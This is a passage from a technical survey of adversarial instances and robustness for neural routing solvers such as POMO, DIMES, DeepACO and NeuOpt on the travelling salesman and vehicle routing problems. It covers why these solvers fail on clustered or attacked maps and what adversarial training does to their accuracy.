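In their own search, Fravel and colleagues looked for instances that increase a solver's running time. For the TSP, the solver is Concorde, whose gap is zero on every instance it solves. Each instance consists of the 190 distances between 20 cities, which need not correspond to any map. Because Concorde makes random choices, they searched with seven random seeds and then measured the slowest instances they found on 23 other seeds. The table shows the median time in seconds.

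| Instance | Cities | Seeds used in the search | Unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result of random search | 20 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Hardest of 58 TSPLIB instances | 229 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| Evolved with CMA | 20 | 9.97 | 1.31 |
| Evolved with Shiwa | 20 | 13.5 | 7.99 |
| Evolved with DiagonalCMA, larger distances allowed | 20 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Hardest solved instance of Hard-TSPLIB | 20 | 33.8 | 28.7 |

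Concorde takes ten times as long to solve the Shiwa instance as the hardest random one, and more than three times as long as a TSPLIB instance with 229 cities. Hand-crafted instances are even harder. The search used no knowledge of the weaknesses in Concorde's method, whereas Hard-TSPLIB was designed to exploit them, and 23 of its 40 instances exceeded the 60-second limit.

The instance found by CMA lost 87% of its apparent difficulty on unseen seeds, so most of that difficulty came from the solver's bad luck with the original seven seeds. The attack on MatNet similarly lost its effect once the network tried sixteen random labellings. Anyone who attacks a solver that samples its routes should repeat the measurement with fresh samples.

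Fravel and colleagues also investigated why Concorde is slow to solve the Shiwa instance. They ran 2-opt on it from 300 starting routes, and 262 runs ended within 1% of the optimum. Good routes are therefore easy to find for this instance, and Concorde presumably spends its time proving that no better route exists than the best one found. Neural solvers don't prove optimality, so these instances would reveal little about POMO or MatNet.

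The proposal itself applies to neural solvers, since the search can maximise any reproducible measure. For a neural solver, that measure should be the optimality gap. Fravel and colleagues say the result is only a lower bound on how badly a solver can behave, within a given format and budget. Even so, a largest gap of 3% after two million evaluations would be much more informative than an average gap over uniform maps.

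### Coverage, cost and realism

Generation can produce instances that no small perturbation of a uniform map would, such as a map with a large hole in the middle. A generator whose instances consistently have large optimality gaps also shows that the solver fails on a whole family of instances, which a single evolved map doesn't show.

This approach requires computing a reference route for every candidate instance. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by inserting cities only where the new optimal route follows from the old one, but an instance generated from scratch has no earlier optimum to work from. The procedure of Fravel and colleagues requires 1.6 to 2.1 million evaluations in total. At the speeds that Zhou and colleagues recorded on 1,000 perturbed instances, Concorde would need 8 to 11 hours to solve 1.6 to 2.1 million 100-city TSP instances, and HGS would need 16 to 21 days for the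 same number of CVRP instances.

An attacker could reduce computation by comparing the network with farthest insertion during the search and running the strong solver only on the last few hundred candidates. This would miss instances on which both the network and farthest insertion fail.

It is harder to know whether an instance matters in practice when it is generated from scratch than when it is a perturbation of a real one. If a perturbation moves five customers on a retailer's real route plan, the retailer can judge whether such a change could happen. A table of 190 freely chosen distances comes with no real plan to compare it to. Some of Fravel and colleagues' instances also violate the triangle inequality, so they can't be tables of shortest driving distances.

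The search format can exclude such cases in advance. If every candidate is a selection of 100 addresses from a company's customer list, with the real driving distances between them, the company's vans could face any instance the search finds.

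## Solvers that improve a route or add search

Most of the networks attacked so far build a route without revising it. If POMO visits the wrong city early on, it has to build the rest of the route around that mistake. A solver that keeps changing a finished route can undo such mistakes, and so can a search program that starts from a network's predictions.

### Networks that choose the moves

A learned improvement solver makes one move after another and records the shortest route so far. A 100-city route has 4,850 possible 2-opt moves, and most of them lengthen a route that is already fairly good, so the network has to find the few that shorten it. Later versions exchange more edges at once. For 3-opt, as *Learning for routing* describes, the network selects the edges to remove, then chooses how to reconnect the pieces. DACT, a solver from 2021, keeps separate vectors for a city's location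 on the map and its position in the current route, because mixing the two adds noise.

*Learning to Search Feasible and Infeasible Regions of Routing Problems* (2023) introduced NeuOpt, which can vary the number of edges it exchanges at each step. On the CVRP, NeuOpt can also pass through routes that overload a van while it searches for valid ones. Its gap on clean 100-city TSP maps was 0.33% after 1,000 steps, 0.05% after 5,000 and 0.02% after 10,000. The whole test set took 17 minutes with 1,000 steps and 2.8 hours with 10,000. DACT's gap was 0.10% after 10,000 steps, so both solvers can get below POMO's 0.14% if they run long enough.

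NeuroLKH runs its neural network once, before the search, to score the edges of the graph. The classical program LKH then builds its list of candidate edges from those scores and does all the work of improving the route.

### Why the gradient attack works less well

The gradient attack on POMO uses the probability that the network produces a particular route. For an improvement solver, the corresponding probability covers a whole sequence of moves m₁, …, m_T:

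p(m₁, …, m_T | X) = p(m₁ | X, π₀) · p(m₂ | X, π₁) · … · p(m_T | X, π_{T−1}),

where X is the map, π₀ is the starting route and π_t is the route after t moves. The solver returns the shortest route it has seen, which has length

B = min( c(π₀), c(π₁), …, c(π_T) ).

By the same derivation as for POMO, an attacker who wanted to increase B would follow the gradient

E[ B · ∇ log p(m₁, …, m_T | X) + ∇B ].

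An attacker can estimate this by running the solver many times. But log p is now a sum over every move, so a run of 10,000 steps contributes 10,000 noisy terms, compared with about 100 for a solver that builds a 100-city route. Many of the 10,000 moves have no effect on B because the search makes them while exploring routes longer than the best one so far.

The minimum also causes a problem when every run on a map ends with the optimal route. B is then the same each time, and the average of B · ∇ log p is zero because the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to one. Only ∇B is left, and following it lengthens the optimal route by as much as the solver's, so the attacker can't tell which direction would make the solver fail.

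One way around this is to attack a shortened search of perhaps 50 steps, where different runs still end with routes of different lengths, and then test the resulting maps on the full search. This is a transfer attack from a weak version of the solver to a strong one, and it may fail because the extra steps can improve the poor routes left by the short search.

When a conventional program does the searching, as in NeuroLKH, gradients can't be computed through the search. *Position* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for tree search, which is also slow. Researchers therefore train the networks that guide tree search on a substitute loss that ignores the search. An attacker who maximises that loss can make the network's predictions much worse without making the final route any longer.

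### What a black-box attack would have to measure

A black-box attacker needs only the solver's routes, but has to decide how long the solver may run, and that limit can determine whether an attack looks serious or negligible. If each step on a clean map has a 1% chance of reaching the best route, a run of 1,000 steps almost always finds it. If an attack lowers the chance to 0.1% per step, the solver misses the best route in 37% of runs of 1,000 steps, but in fewer than 1% of runs of 5,000.

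The attacker should therefore fix the number of steps while searching for bad maps, then measure the gap at several step counts on both the attacked and the clean maps. If the gap on the attacked maps shrinks towards the gap on the clean maps as the steps increase, the attack has only slowed the solver. If it stays large, the solver is stuck among bad routes, which is a more serious failure.

The solver's result also depends on its starting route and random choices. An attacker who tests each map once will tend to select maps on which the solver was unlucky, as happened with one of the evolved Concorde instances. Repeating each measurement from several starting routes avoids this but slows the attack. Longer searches also slow it, since NeuOpt takes about ten times as long per map to run 10,000 steps as to run 1,000.

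Zhou and colleagues observed in 2024 that published attacks dealt mainly with construction solvers, and that still seems to be true. The attack in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, from January 2026, targets only solvers built on POMO, a construction method. No well-known attack is designed for DACT, NeuOpt or NeuroLKH, though a less prominent one may exist.

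The closest evidence comes from local search without a neural network. LKH3 did only slightly worse when Lu and colleagues halved the lengths of connections, but guided local search did much worse on the maps that Duan and colleagues evolved. Keeping the best route found so far ensures that more steps can't make the result worse, but the search can still get stuck on a poor route.

Results on difficult benchmark instances are more encouraging. *DCL-GPGLS* uses an evolutionary method to write the formula that determines which edges guided local search penalises. It was trained on 35 CVRP instances with 100 to 260 customers and had an average gap of 1.55% to the best known solutions on 65 others with 265 to 1,000 customers. Zhou and colleagues ran POMO on ten of those 65, and its gap averaged 17.6%. POMO had been trained only on instances with 100 customers, so the comparison does not separate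 the benefit of search from the effect of instance size.

The 65 instances test distribution shift rather than an attack, because nobody chose them to defeat the local search. The paper also compares six ways of choosing training instances, some of which favour instances that the current formulas solve badly. All six ended with average gaps between 1.55% and 1.64%, which suggests that solution quality depends mostly on the local search and little on the choice of training instances.

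### Testing DIMES on maps built against POMO

Zhou and colleagues ran a transfer test on two solvers that combine a network with search, using the 1,000 perturbed 100-city maps they had built with POMO's gradients. One solver was DIMES, whose network predicts a heat map, as ConvTSP's does, but is trained by reinforcement learning. DIMES can turn the heat map into a route greedily, by sampling, or with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly exchanges edges, guided by the heat map. It can also fine-tune the network on each instance before solving it. The times are for all 1,000 maps.

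| DIMES with | Clean gap | Perturbed gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 14.65% | 19.29% | 1.3 minutes |
| Sampling | 13.50% | 18.24% | 1.4 minutes |
| Fine-tuning and greedy decoding | 5.21% | 12.12% | 2.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning and sampling | 5.11% | 11.87% | 2.5 hours |
| Tree search | 0.05% | 0.19% | 2.5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning and tree search | 0.03% | 0.16% | 2.5 hours |

Which version is most robust depends on whether one compares relative or absolute increases in the gap. Greedy decoding has the smallest relative increase, about a third, while the gap with tree search almost quadruples. But the gap with tree search grows by only 0.14 percentage points, or about 20 metres on a 15 km trip, and greedy decoding was already worse than farthest insertion on clean maps. A solver that starts out that badly has less room to deteriorate, so a small relative increase is weak evidence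 of robustness.

Fine-tuning improves the greedy routes by 9.4 points on the clean maps but only 7.2 on the perturbed ones, so it widens the difference between them. Tree search alone is faster than fine-tuning and produces much better routes.

Even without search, DIMES had a far smaller gap on these maps than POMO's 35.8%. That doesn't show that DIMES's network is more robust, because Zhou and colleagues built the maps to attack POMO.

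### DeepACO and the missing comparison

The other solver was DeepACO, a version of ant colony optimisation. The ordinary algorithm favours short edges and edges from good earlier routes. DeepACO replaces the preference for short edges with scores from a neural network. Zhou and colleagues had it build 100 routes per iteration and recorded the gap as the iterations went on.

| Method | Iterations | Clean gap | Perturbed gap |
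|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony without a network | 1 | 98.65% | 40.87% |
| Ant colony without a network | 100 | 20.31% | 10.92% |
| DeepACO | 1 | 13.65% | 25.50% |
| DeepACO | 100 | 5.08% | 9.71% |
| DeepACO with local search | 1 | 0.46% | 0.31% |
| DeepACO with local search | 100 | 0.02% | 0.00% |

The ordinary ant colony does much better on the perturbed maps than on the clean ones. Outlying cities may explain this, because every route must include the long trips to them, which make any detour elsewhere a smaller percentage of the total length. But DeepACO does worse on the perturbed maps. After 100 iterations, its network reduces the gap by 15.2 percentage points on clean maps, but by only 1.2 on perturbed ones.

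This is clearer evidence of a failing network than the change in DeepACO's own gap. The maps became easier for the search, yet the combined solver did worse, so the network's guidance must have lost most of its value. The result also shows that the attack transfers between quite different networks, since Zhou and colleagues didn't use DeepACO to build the maps.

Adding local search removes the damage. The gap is smaller on the perturbed maps after one iteration and rounds to zero after 100. But Zhou and colleagues did not run local search on routes from an ordinary ant colony, so the table doesn't show whether the network helps once local search is used. The search may simply be repairing whatever routes it receives.

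### Tree search without a useful heat map

Xia and colleagues tested this possibility for tree search by replacing the network's heat map with one that gave every edge the same score of 10⁻¹⁰. The search starts from a random route that it has improved with 2-opt, and then samples exchanges of several edges. It prefers edges with a high value of

Z(i, j) = W(i, j) / Ω(i) + α · √( ln(M + 1) / (Q(i, j) + 1) ).

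W is the weight of an edge and begins at 100 times its heat-map score. Ω(i) is the average weight of the edges at city i, M counts all the edge choices so far, and Q counts the choices of this particular edge. The second term encourages the search to try neglected edges, and α controls how strongly. When an exchange shortens the route from c to c′, each added edge gains

β · [ exp( (c − c′) / c ) − 1 ]

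in weight, where β sets how quickly the search learns.

If all heat-map scores are equal, the first term starts at 1 for every edge, so the heat map favours none of them. The starting weights are also so small that the first successful exchange outweighs them. The search then relies almost entirely on the results of its earlier exchanges, and it still measures the actual length of every route.

It did about as well as it did with trained networks. The table gives gaps on clean maps under the same search settings. DIFUSCO is a diffusion solver, and SoftDist is a formula that favours short edges and has one adjustable number.

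| Source of the heat map | 500 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.90% | 1.56% |
| SoftDist | 1.03% | 1.73% |
| Equal scores for all edges | 1.06% | 1.85% |
| DIMES | 1.26% | 2.11% |

DIMES, the solver from the transfer test, did worse than equal scores at both sizes, so its 0.19% gap on the perturbed maps is almost no evidence that its network is robust. The same search might have reached 0.19% or less without a network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that adding search makes a model's robustness hard to judge, and cite the near-zero heat map as the reason.

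*Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) found that the search settings can matter more than the network. With equal scores, the gap on 1,000 cities was 5.49% under the default settings and 1.06% after tuning. With DIMES on 10,000 cities, the gap ranged from 4.86% to 91.31% depending only on the search settings. So a heat map can still help a badly tuned search, and two attacked solvers are comparable only if their searches were tuned with equal effort.

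A misleading heat map could also be worse than none. If the network gives a wrong edge a probability of 0.9, that edge's weight starts at 90, while an exchange that shortens the route by 1% adds only about 0.01β to the weights of better edges, so the search may keep returning to the wrong edge for a long time. Running the same search twice on the attacked instances, once with the network's heat map and once with equal scores, would show whether the attack had made the network useless or harmful.

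An attacker could also target the search instead of the network. These programs save time by considering only a short list of candidate edges for each city. If the list holds the ten nearest neighbours and the map has two tight clusters of 50 cities, no candidate edge joins the clusters. The search can't add a new connection between them, so it has to keep those in its starting route, even if they are badly placed. Fresh starting routes or a longer list would help, though both take time.

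### The price of robustness through search

Zhou and colleagues write that these methods gain robustness through heavy search and hours of running time. For DIMES, the hours were spent on fine-tuning, and tree search took little more than a minute longer than greedy decoding. DeepACO with local search needed 5.6 hours for 100 iterations. A single iteration already gives a gap of 0.31% on the perturbed maps, and would take about 3.4 minutes if running time is proportional to the number of iterations.

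Classical solvers are still the better choice for the plain TSP. On 32 processor cores, Concorde solved the same 1,000 maps in about an eighth of the time DIMES needed with tree search. Xia and colleagues gave LKH3 the same processor and search time as tree search. Their figures imply that LKH3's gap on 500 cities was about 0.06%, compared with 1.06% for tree search with equal scores.

Adding search makes more sense for a routing problem that has no strong classical solver. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, these searches are usually specific to one problem, so a problem with different constraints needs a new one. A learned improvement solver such as NeuOpt could reduce that work, though on the clean 100-customer CVRP it took 28 minutes to reach a gap of 1.94% and 1.9 days to reach 0.15%.

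## Why the solvers fail

Local search can repair a bad route whatever the cause, so its success is weak evidence of why the network failed. There are four main explanations for the failure. The training maps may be too alike. The network may rely on patterns that hold only in its training data, or it may be too small. Finally, it may be able to narrow the next city down to a few good candidates but not reliably pick the best one. Several published experiments are relevant to more than one of these explanations.

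### Training on one kind of map

Askari and colleagues took four solvers trained on uniform 100-city maps and ran them on seven layouts, with one greedy route per map. The table gives the average gaps on 100 cities for six of the layouts. The seventh, a grid, gave almost the same results as uniform maps. Expansion pushes cities away from a random line, and mixed maps combine uniform and clustered cities.

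| Layout | Attention Model | POMO | LEHD | L2C-Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.35% | 0.85% | 0.57% | 0.46% |
| Implosion | 4.50% | 0.87% | 0.59% | 0.46% |
| Explosion | 6.55% | 2.12% | 0.63% | 0.45% |
| Mixed | 7.24% | 4.77% | 1.03% | 0.86% |
| Expansion | 12.63% | 4.59% | 5.16% | 2.55% |
| Clustered | 41.40% | 7.00% | 1.49% | 1.06% |

Every solver's gap at least doubles on clustered maps, and POMO's grows eightfold. The layout alone causes these increases, because all the maps have the same number of cities as the training maps. Implosion does almost no harm, so a layout can be new to a solver without being difficult.

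If narrow training data cause the failures, changing the data should change which maps are difficult. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps, its gap fell from 7.00% to 2.61% on the clustered test maps but rose from 0.85% to 3.18% on uniform maps.

They also write that cluster training improved POMO on every layout, but this refers to 500-city maps. With 100 cities, the retrained version did worse on the uniform, grid, implosion and explosion layouts. On uniform maps, it was still worse with 200 cities (7.83% against 4.22%) and did better only with 500 (24.56% against 34.01%).

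Comparisons between problem sizes are safest on uniform maps. On expansion maps, LEHD visited the outermost cities in the wrong order on 50% of the 100-city maps but only 0.9% of the 200-city maps. Maps with more cities are unlikely to be that much easier, so the generator's settings probably differed between the two sizes.

The original POMO's 34% gap on uniform 500-city maps is almost as large as its gap under the gradient attack, although the attack figure is for the best of 800 routes. Putting five times as many cities in the same square reduces the typical distance between neighbours to about 45% of what it was. An attack that squeezes most cities together also shortens these distances. A simple test would be to shrink a uniform 100-city map to 45% of its width. This doesn't change the best order of cities, so any increase in the gap would show that the network handles short distances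 badly.

Clustering does less damage on the CVRP than on the TSP. With 100 customers, it raised POMO's gap by 2.5 percentage points, from 2.98% to 5.49%, compared with 6.2 points on the TSP. This helps to explain why the gradient attack also did less damage on the CVRP. According to the appendix of Zhou and colleagues, that attack changed customers' positions as well as their demands, so fixed positions can't explain its milder effect.

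### A fixed sweep around the map

All the solvers in the table learned from uniform maps, but clustering hurt some far more than others. Askari and colleagues looked for the reason in how each solver builds its route.

They first drew a line from the starting city to the second city on the route, and tracked the direction of each later city relative to that line. On average, POMO visits the cities clockwise and the Attention Model anti-clockwise, while the other two solvers have no consistent direction. They then divided each map into layers by removing the outermost cities, then the outermost of those that remained, and so on. POMO and the Attention Model move back and forth between outer and inner layers much more than the other two solvers.

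A sweep like this visits evenly spread cities with little extra distance. On a clustered map, it makes the route leave a cluster before visiting all its cities and return for the rest later.

The likely cause is the small decoder. A single decoder layer makes all of POMO's choices, whereas LEHD has one encoder layer and six decoder layers. Three experiments support this account:

- **Predicting later choices.** Askari and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal vectors to predict which cities each solver would choose later. On 100-city maps, they could predict LEHD's choice two steps ahead with up to 86% accuracy, and three steps ahead with 58%. For POMO and the Attention Model, accuracy fell sharply after the immediate next city.
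- **Moving later cities.** They took cases where the solver's second choice had a probability above 20%, and moved the cities that would follow it closer together. This made LEHD more likely to switch to the second choice. POMO's probabilities changed much less.
- **Replacing the start.** They replaced the internal vector of the starting city with that of a visited city in another direction. When the two directions differed by 150 to 180 degrees, LEHD's remaining route resembled its original order in reverse more than the original order itself (similarities of 0.54 and 0.39). POMO's similarity to its original order stayed at about 0.96 whatever the direction.

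POMO's choice of each city depends little on where the route must go afterwards. This adds little to the route's length when the cities are evenly spread, but much more when they are clustered and a wrong choice means an extra trip between clusters.

The retrained POMO moves back and forth between layers within one cluster before going on to the next, so training on clustered data changed where this movement happens but not the direction in which the solver works its way round.

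A bad route that follows a regular sweep can also pass some tests. On clustered 100-city maps, POMO visited the outermost cities in the wrong order less often than LEHD (8% of maps against 13%), although its gap was almost five times as large. The number of crossings is a better guide to route quality here. POMO's routes crossed themselves 1.19 times on average, compared with 0.36 for LEHD and 13.6 for the Attention Model.

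These experiments used ordinary changes of layout and included no adversarial maps. Measuring direction and layers on the maps that Zhou and colleagues built to attack POMO would show whether the same sweep explains POMO's failures on those maps.

### Labels and spurious features

A spurious feature is a property of the training data that helps a network score well without helping it solve the problem in general. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) argue that networks trained on hard problems are prone to learning such features, because a fast program can't generate a representative set of solved examples.

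Their proof is about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a map has a round trip of at most 15 km. Suppose a fast program uses random numbers to generate maps together with correct answers:

1. Anyone who has the random numbers behind a map can run the program again and confirm the answer. They are a short, easily checked proof of that answer, whether it is yes or no.
2. A "yes" always has a short proof, namely the route. Complexity theorists widely believe that some "no" answers have none, an assumption written NP ≠ coNP.
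3. The program therefore can't generate every map with its answer. The question restricted to the maps it does generate is no longer NP-hard.

Yehuda and colleagues illustrate the danger with a problem about database queries. They solved a small set of examples exactly, then made 99 altered copies of each without changing the answer. A network trained on 15 million such examples reached 94.2% accuracy on new examples from the same generator. Its accuracy was lower on a complete set of 537 million small examples, even though always answering "no" would have scored over 90% on that set.

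They also construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which almost every example from any fast generator can be solved by reading only its first bit. This is a worst case, and no similar result is known for the TSP.

The theorem doesn't apply to POMO, the Attention Model or MatNet, because it covers only generators that supply answers with the training instances. These solvers use reinforcement learning on unsolved instances, an approach Yehuda and colleagues explicitly exempt. A program that places 100 cities at random can produce any 100-city map, up to rounding, including the hardest.

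ConvTSP did learn from solved examples, but the solutions came from Concorde, whose running time can grow faster than the theorem allows. Geisler and colleagues extend the argument to this case by reasoning that a small enough sample of solved maps could have come from a fast generator, so it may have the same defects. But a program that prints a stored list of maps is also fast, and such a program could produce any finite training set, including one made up entirely of very hard maps. Their reasoning alone therefore doesn't show that ConvTSP's training maps were easy.

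The theorem applies to the insertion attack of Geisler and colleagues, which alters solved maps much as Yehuda and colleagues altered their database queries. The altered maps can expose failures that the training data missed, but like the training data, they can't cover the whole problem.

Neural solvers can be fragile even when they train without labelled data. POMO and the Attention Model, which don't learn from solved examples, had much larger gaps on clustered maps, a layout new to them, than LEHD, which does learn from solved examples and had a gap of 1.49%. This suggests that labelled data isn't the main source of fragility, but it doesn't prove that labels are harmless, because the solvers' networks differ in other ways too.

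Networks can pick up spurious features even when trained without labels, as in POMO's sensitivity to rotation. To measure this sensitivity, Askari and colleagues ran each map at six angles and subtracted the smallest gap from the largest. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, for maps of 100 cities.

| Layout | Attention Model | POMO | LEHD | L2C-Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
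| Uniform | 4.84 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Clustered | 79.98 | 11.61 | 2.39 | 1.56 |

On uniform maps, POMO's difference is twice its average gap. Some of this may come from unfamiliar coordinates, because rotating a map by three of the angles (60, 120 and 210 degrees) can move corner cities outside the unit square. The clockwise sweep can't explain it, since a clockwise route stays clockwise when the map is rotated. Mirroring the maps would test the sweep, because it turns a clockwise route into an anti-clockwise one.

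### Too small a network

Geisler and colleagues argue that a solver can in principle be both accurate and robust. Training image classifiers for robustness often makes them less accurate on ordinary images, but routing need not involve this trade-off because every instance has a definite optimal cost. A large enough network could therefore do well on both clean and attacked instances, although training might not find the weights it needs.

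Training POMO on attacked maps raised its gap on clean maps from 0.144% to 0.365%, which Zhou and colleagues blame on insufficient capacity. To test this explanation, they trained a larger POMO with 18 encoder layers, first on uniform maps and then on attacked ones. The table compares it with smaller networks that had the same two kinds of training.

| Solver | Parameters | Clean gap | Attacked gap |
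|---|---|---|---|
| One POMO | about 1 million | 0.365% | 0.390% |
| One larger POMO | 3.64 million | 0.335% | 0.406% |
| Three POMOs, shortest route kept | about 3 million | 0.255% | 0.295% |

More than tripling the network's size reduced the gap on clean maps by only 0.03 percentage points and did not reduce the gap on attacked maps. Three ordinary networks did better with fewer parameters in total, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the variety of routes the networks produce. Having three networks attempt every map also helps even if none of them improves individually.

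The comparison measures the side effects of a defence. Testing whether a small network caused the original failure would require attacking the larger POMO before it had trained on any attacked maps, and Zhou and colleagues give no figure for that. But the ordinary POMO cut its gap on the attacked maps from 35.8% to 0.390% with no added parameters, so it was already large enough to solve them well. Limited capacity might explain a few tenths of a percentage point of the original gap, but not the other 35 or so points.

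Where the layers are added may matter more than how many there are. The larger POMO has extra layers only in its encoder, but the work of Askari and colleagues suggests that the decoder is the weak part. A POMO with more decoder layers would be a better test.

### Choosing one city at a time

A construction solver can't undo a choice. If it has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, about 63% of its 100-city routes will contain at least one. Fang, Weng and Ban (2025), in *ASAP*, argue that these mistakes come from requiring the network to pick the single best action. They say that a network on unfamiliar data can still identify several promising actions, even when it ranks them in the wrong order, and call this the Satisficing Generalization Edge.

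Their method, also called ASAP, splits each decision into two stages. A proposal network shortlists actions, and a selection network picks one of them. They prove that two stages choose the best action more often than one stage does, even with the same network in both, if that network gives the best of n actions a probability above 1/(n − 1). Suppose there are three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A shortlist of two includes the best action 90% of the time. When it does, the selection network picks that action with probability 0.6/0.8 = 75%, so the two stages choose it 67.5% of the time instead of 60%.

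This theorem assumes that the solver samples cities from its probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the most probable city on the shortlist is also the most probable city overall, so using the same network twice changes nothing. Any benefit must then come from a selection network with different weights.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the shortlist is less sensitive than the final choice to errors in the network's probabilities. The shortlist must be longer than about

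ln( (n − 1) · p\* · p ) / p,

where p is the probability that the network gives the best action and p\* is the probability that an ideal policy gives it. With 100 candidate cities and p\* = 1, the shortlist needs about 8 cities if p is 0.5 and 23 if p is 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the network is most confused.

The direct evidence for the idea comes from work on packing boxes into a container. Fang and colleagues used a tree search to estimate the best action, which was among the network's top three choices more than 65% of the time on every dataset. A shortlist of those three would therefore miss the best action in up to about a third of cases.

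For routing, the evidence is less direct. On clustered 100-city maps, adding ASAP to POMO reduced its gap from 5.22% to 4.32%. (Askari and colleagues reported a 7.00% gap for POMO, but they used their own test maps.) Adding ASAP to INViT, a solver designed to limit interference from distant cities, reduced its gap from 7.14% to 4.80%. About five-sixths of POMO's gap remained, and the second network's extra parameters and training could account for part of the improvement.

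Results from further training also suggest that the shortlist carries over to new maps better than the final choice does. After brief training on clustered maps, ordinary POMO improved only from 5.22% to 5.11%, while POMO with ASAP, whose proposal network stayed fixed, improved from 4.32% to 3.85%. In a variant with a different initial training method, updating only the selection network gave 3.82%, compared with 4.05% for updating both networks.

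A direct test on the TSP would be to stop POMO partway through a route, find the best way to finish it with an exact solver, and check whether the next city in that solution is among POMO's top three. If it usually is on clean maps but not on attacked ones, the attack has damaged the shortlist too, and a better selection network wouldn't be enough.

### Telling the causes apart

The most informative comparison changes the training data and the solver separately. These are gaps on clustered 100-city maps, again from Askari and colleagues.

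| | Trained on uniform maps | Trained on clustered maps |
|---|---|---|
| POMO | 7.00% | 2.61% |
| LEHD | 1.49% | 0.45% |

Training on clustered maps cuts the gap to about a third for both solvers, and switching from POMO to LEHD cuts it to about a fifth with either kind of training. Narrow training data is therefore one cause of the failures, but it can't be the only cause. LEHD differs from POMO in several ways, including a heavier decoder and training on solved examples. Training POMO's network on solved examples would show which of these two differences matters.

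The same figures suggest that choosing one city at a time is not the main cause. POMO and LEHD both append a single city at each step and never revise it, yet their gaps on clustered maps differ greatly. Being unable to revise a choice probably makes other errors worse, which would explain why ASAP helps without closing most of the gap.

Other observations fit every explanation. A gradient attack finds maps on which the solver's routes are long, whatever the cause. Trying many starting cities and rotated copies of the map also helps in every case, because a solver that fails on one attempt may succeed on another.

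Narrow training data and spurious features are the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart, because a regularity survives training only if the training maps rarely penalise it. POMO's sweep adds little to tour length on uniform maps, so training on them did little to discourage it. But POMO kept its clockwise direction when trained on clustered maps, which suggests that more varied maps would correct some of these regularities but not others.

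## Training solvers on adversarial instances

Adversarial training addresses a solver's failures on maps unlike those in its training data. It attacks the solver, trains it on the resulting instances, then repeats the process with the updated solver. This removes nearly all of POMO's gap under the gradient attack, but it can make the solver worse on ordinary maps.

### Minimising the worst case

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that give a low average loss on clean instances. Adversarial training looks for

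min over θ of E[ max ℓ( f_θ(s′), π\*(s′) ) over all s′ in G(s) ],

where the average is over clean instances s, and G(s) is the set of instances that the attack can reach from s. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Neither has an exact solution, so researchers alternate between approximations of the two. A training step by Zhou and colleagues on the 100-city TSP works like this:

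1. Draw 64 uniform maps.
2. Apply one step of the gradient attack to each map, against the current POMO.
3. Have POMO build routes on the attacked maps, and update its weights with REINFORCE as in ordinary training.

The next step attacks the updated network, starting from 64 new maps. Zhou and colleagues took a POMO model already trained on clean maps and trained it on 5 million more instances. POMO's longest ordinary training runs used 200 million.

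The multi-objective defence in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* takes less computation because it attacks only the original solver. Its pool of attacked instances never changes, so it can't include attacks on weaknesses that the solver develops during the extra training.

This table shows the effect of the full loop on a single POMO model. The last column gives the gap on new instances built to attack the retrained network.

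| Problem | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Same attacked instances, after | New attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.144% | 0.365% | 35.8% | 0.390% | 0.330% |
| TSP, 200 cities | 0.736% | 2.151% | 63.5% | 1.248% | 1.154% |
| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.209% | 1.456% | 3.98% | 0.882% | 0.935% |
| CVRP, 200 customers | 2.122% | 3.249% | 16.2% | 1.384% | 1.435% |

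On the 100-city TSP, retraining removed about 99% of the gap on the attacked maps. It also raised the gap on clean maps by 0.22 percentage points, or an extra 33 metres on a 15 km trip. With 200 cities, the gap on clean maps rose more, almost tripling.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Geisler and colleagues give a proof that it doesn't have to. It covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a map has a round trip of at most 15 km:

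1. Suppose that the family of networks includes one that answers every question correctly. Its loss is zero on clean and attacked instances alike.
2. The lowest possible worst-case loss is therefore zero. A network that achieves it must be right on every instance the attack can reach.
3. Those instances include the clean ones, because the attacker may leave an instance unchanged. The most robust network is therefore also perfectly accurate.

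The argument holds only if the perturbations are sound. If an attack changed the right answer but kept the old label, step 1 would fail, because a perfect solver would count as wrong.

The same reasoning applies to routes, with a zero optimality gap in place of a correct answer. Concorde, an exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, is already a solver of this kind. The assumption in step 1 is much stronger for a small, fast network.

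Suppose that training can produce only network A, with gaps of 0.1% on clean maps and 36% on attacked ones, or network B, with gaps of 0.4% on both. Minimising the worst-case gap means choosing B, which raises the clean gap from 0.1% to 0.4%. If a larger family of networks also includes network C, with a gap of zero on both, there is no trade-off between clean and attacked maps. The results of Geisler and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues can therefore both be right, because Geisler and colleagues' proof concerns families that contain a network like C, while Zhou and colleagues measured what happened when they retrained one network with about a million parameters.

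Zhou and colleagues conclude that POMO has too little capacity to do well on both kinds of instance. But judging by their figures, another cause is that the training didn't minimise the worst case. Since the attacker may leave an instance unchanged, the worst-case gap can't be smaller than the clean gap. Yet in every row of the table above, the retrained POMO has a smaller gap on newly attacked instances than on clean ones. So by the end of training, the attack was, on average, producing instances that POMO solved better than the originals.

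The clean maps had become harder than the attacked ones but were no longer in the training data. A simple fix would be to compare each attacked map with its original and train on whichever is harder for the current network. If the gap on clean maps then stayed near 0.144%, capacity would not be the main problem. The larger POMO described earlier had over three times as many parameters but improved very little, which also suggests that capacity is not the whole explanation.

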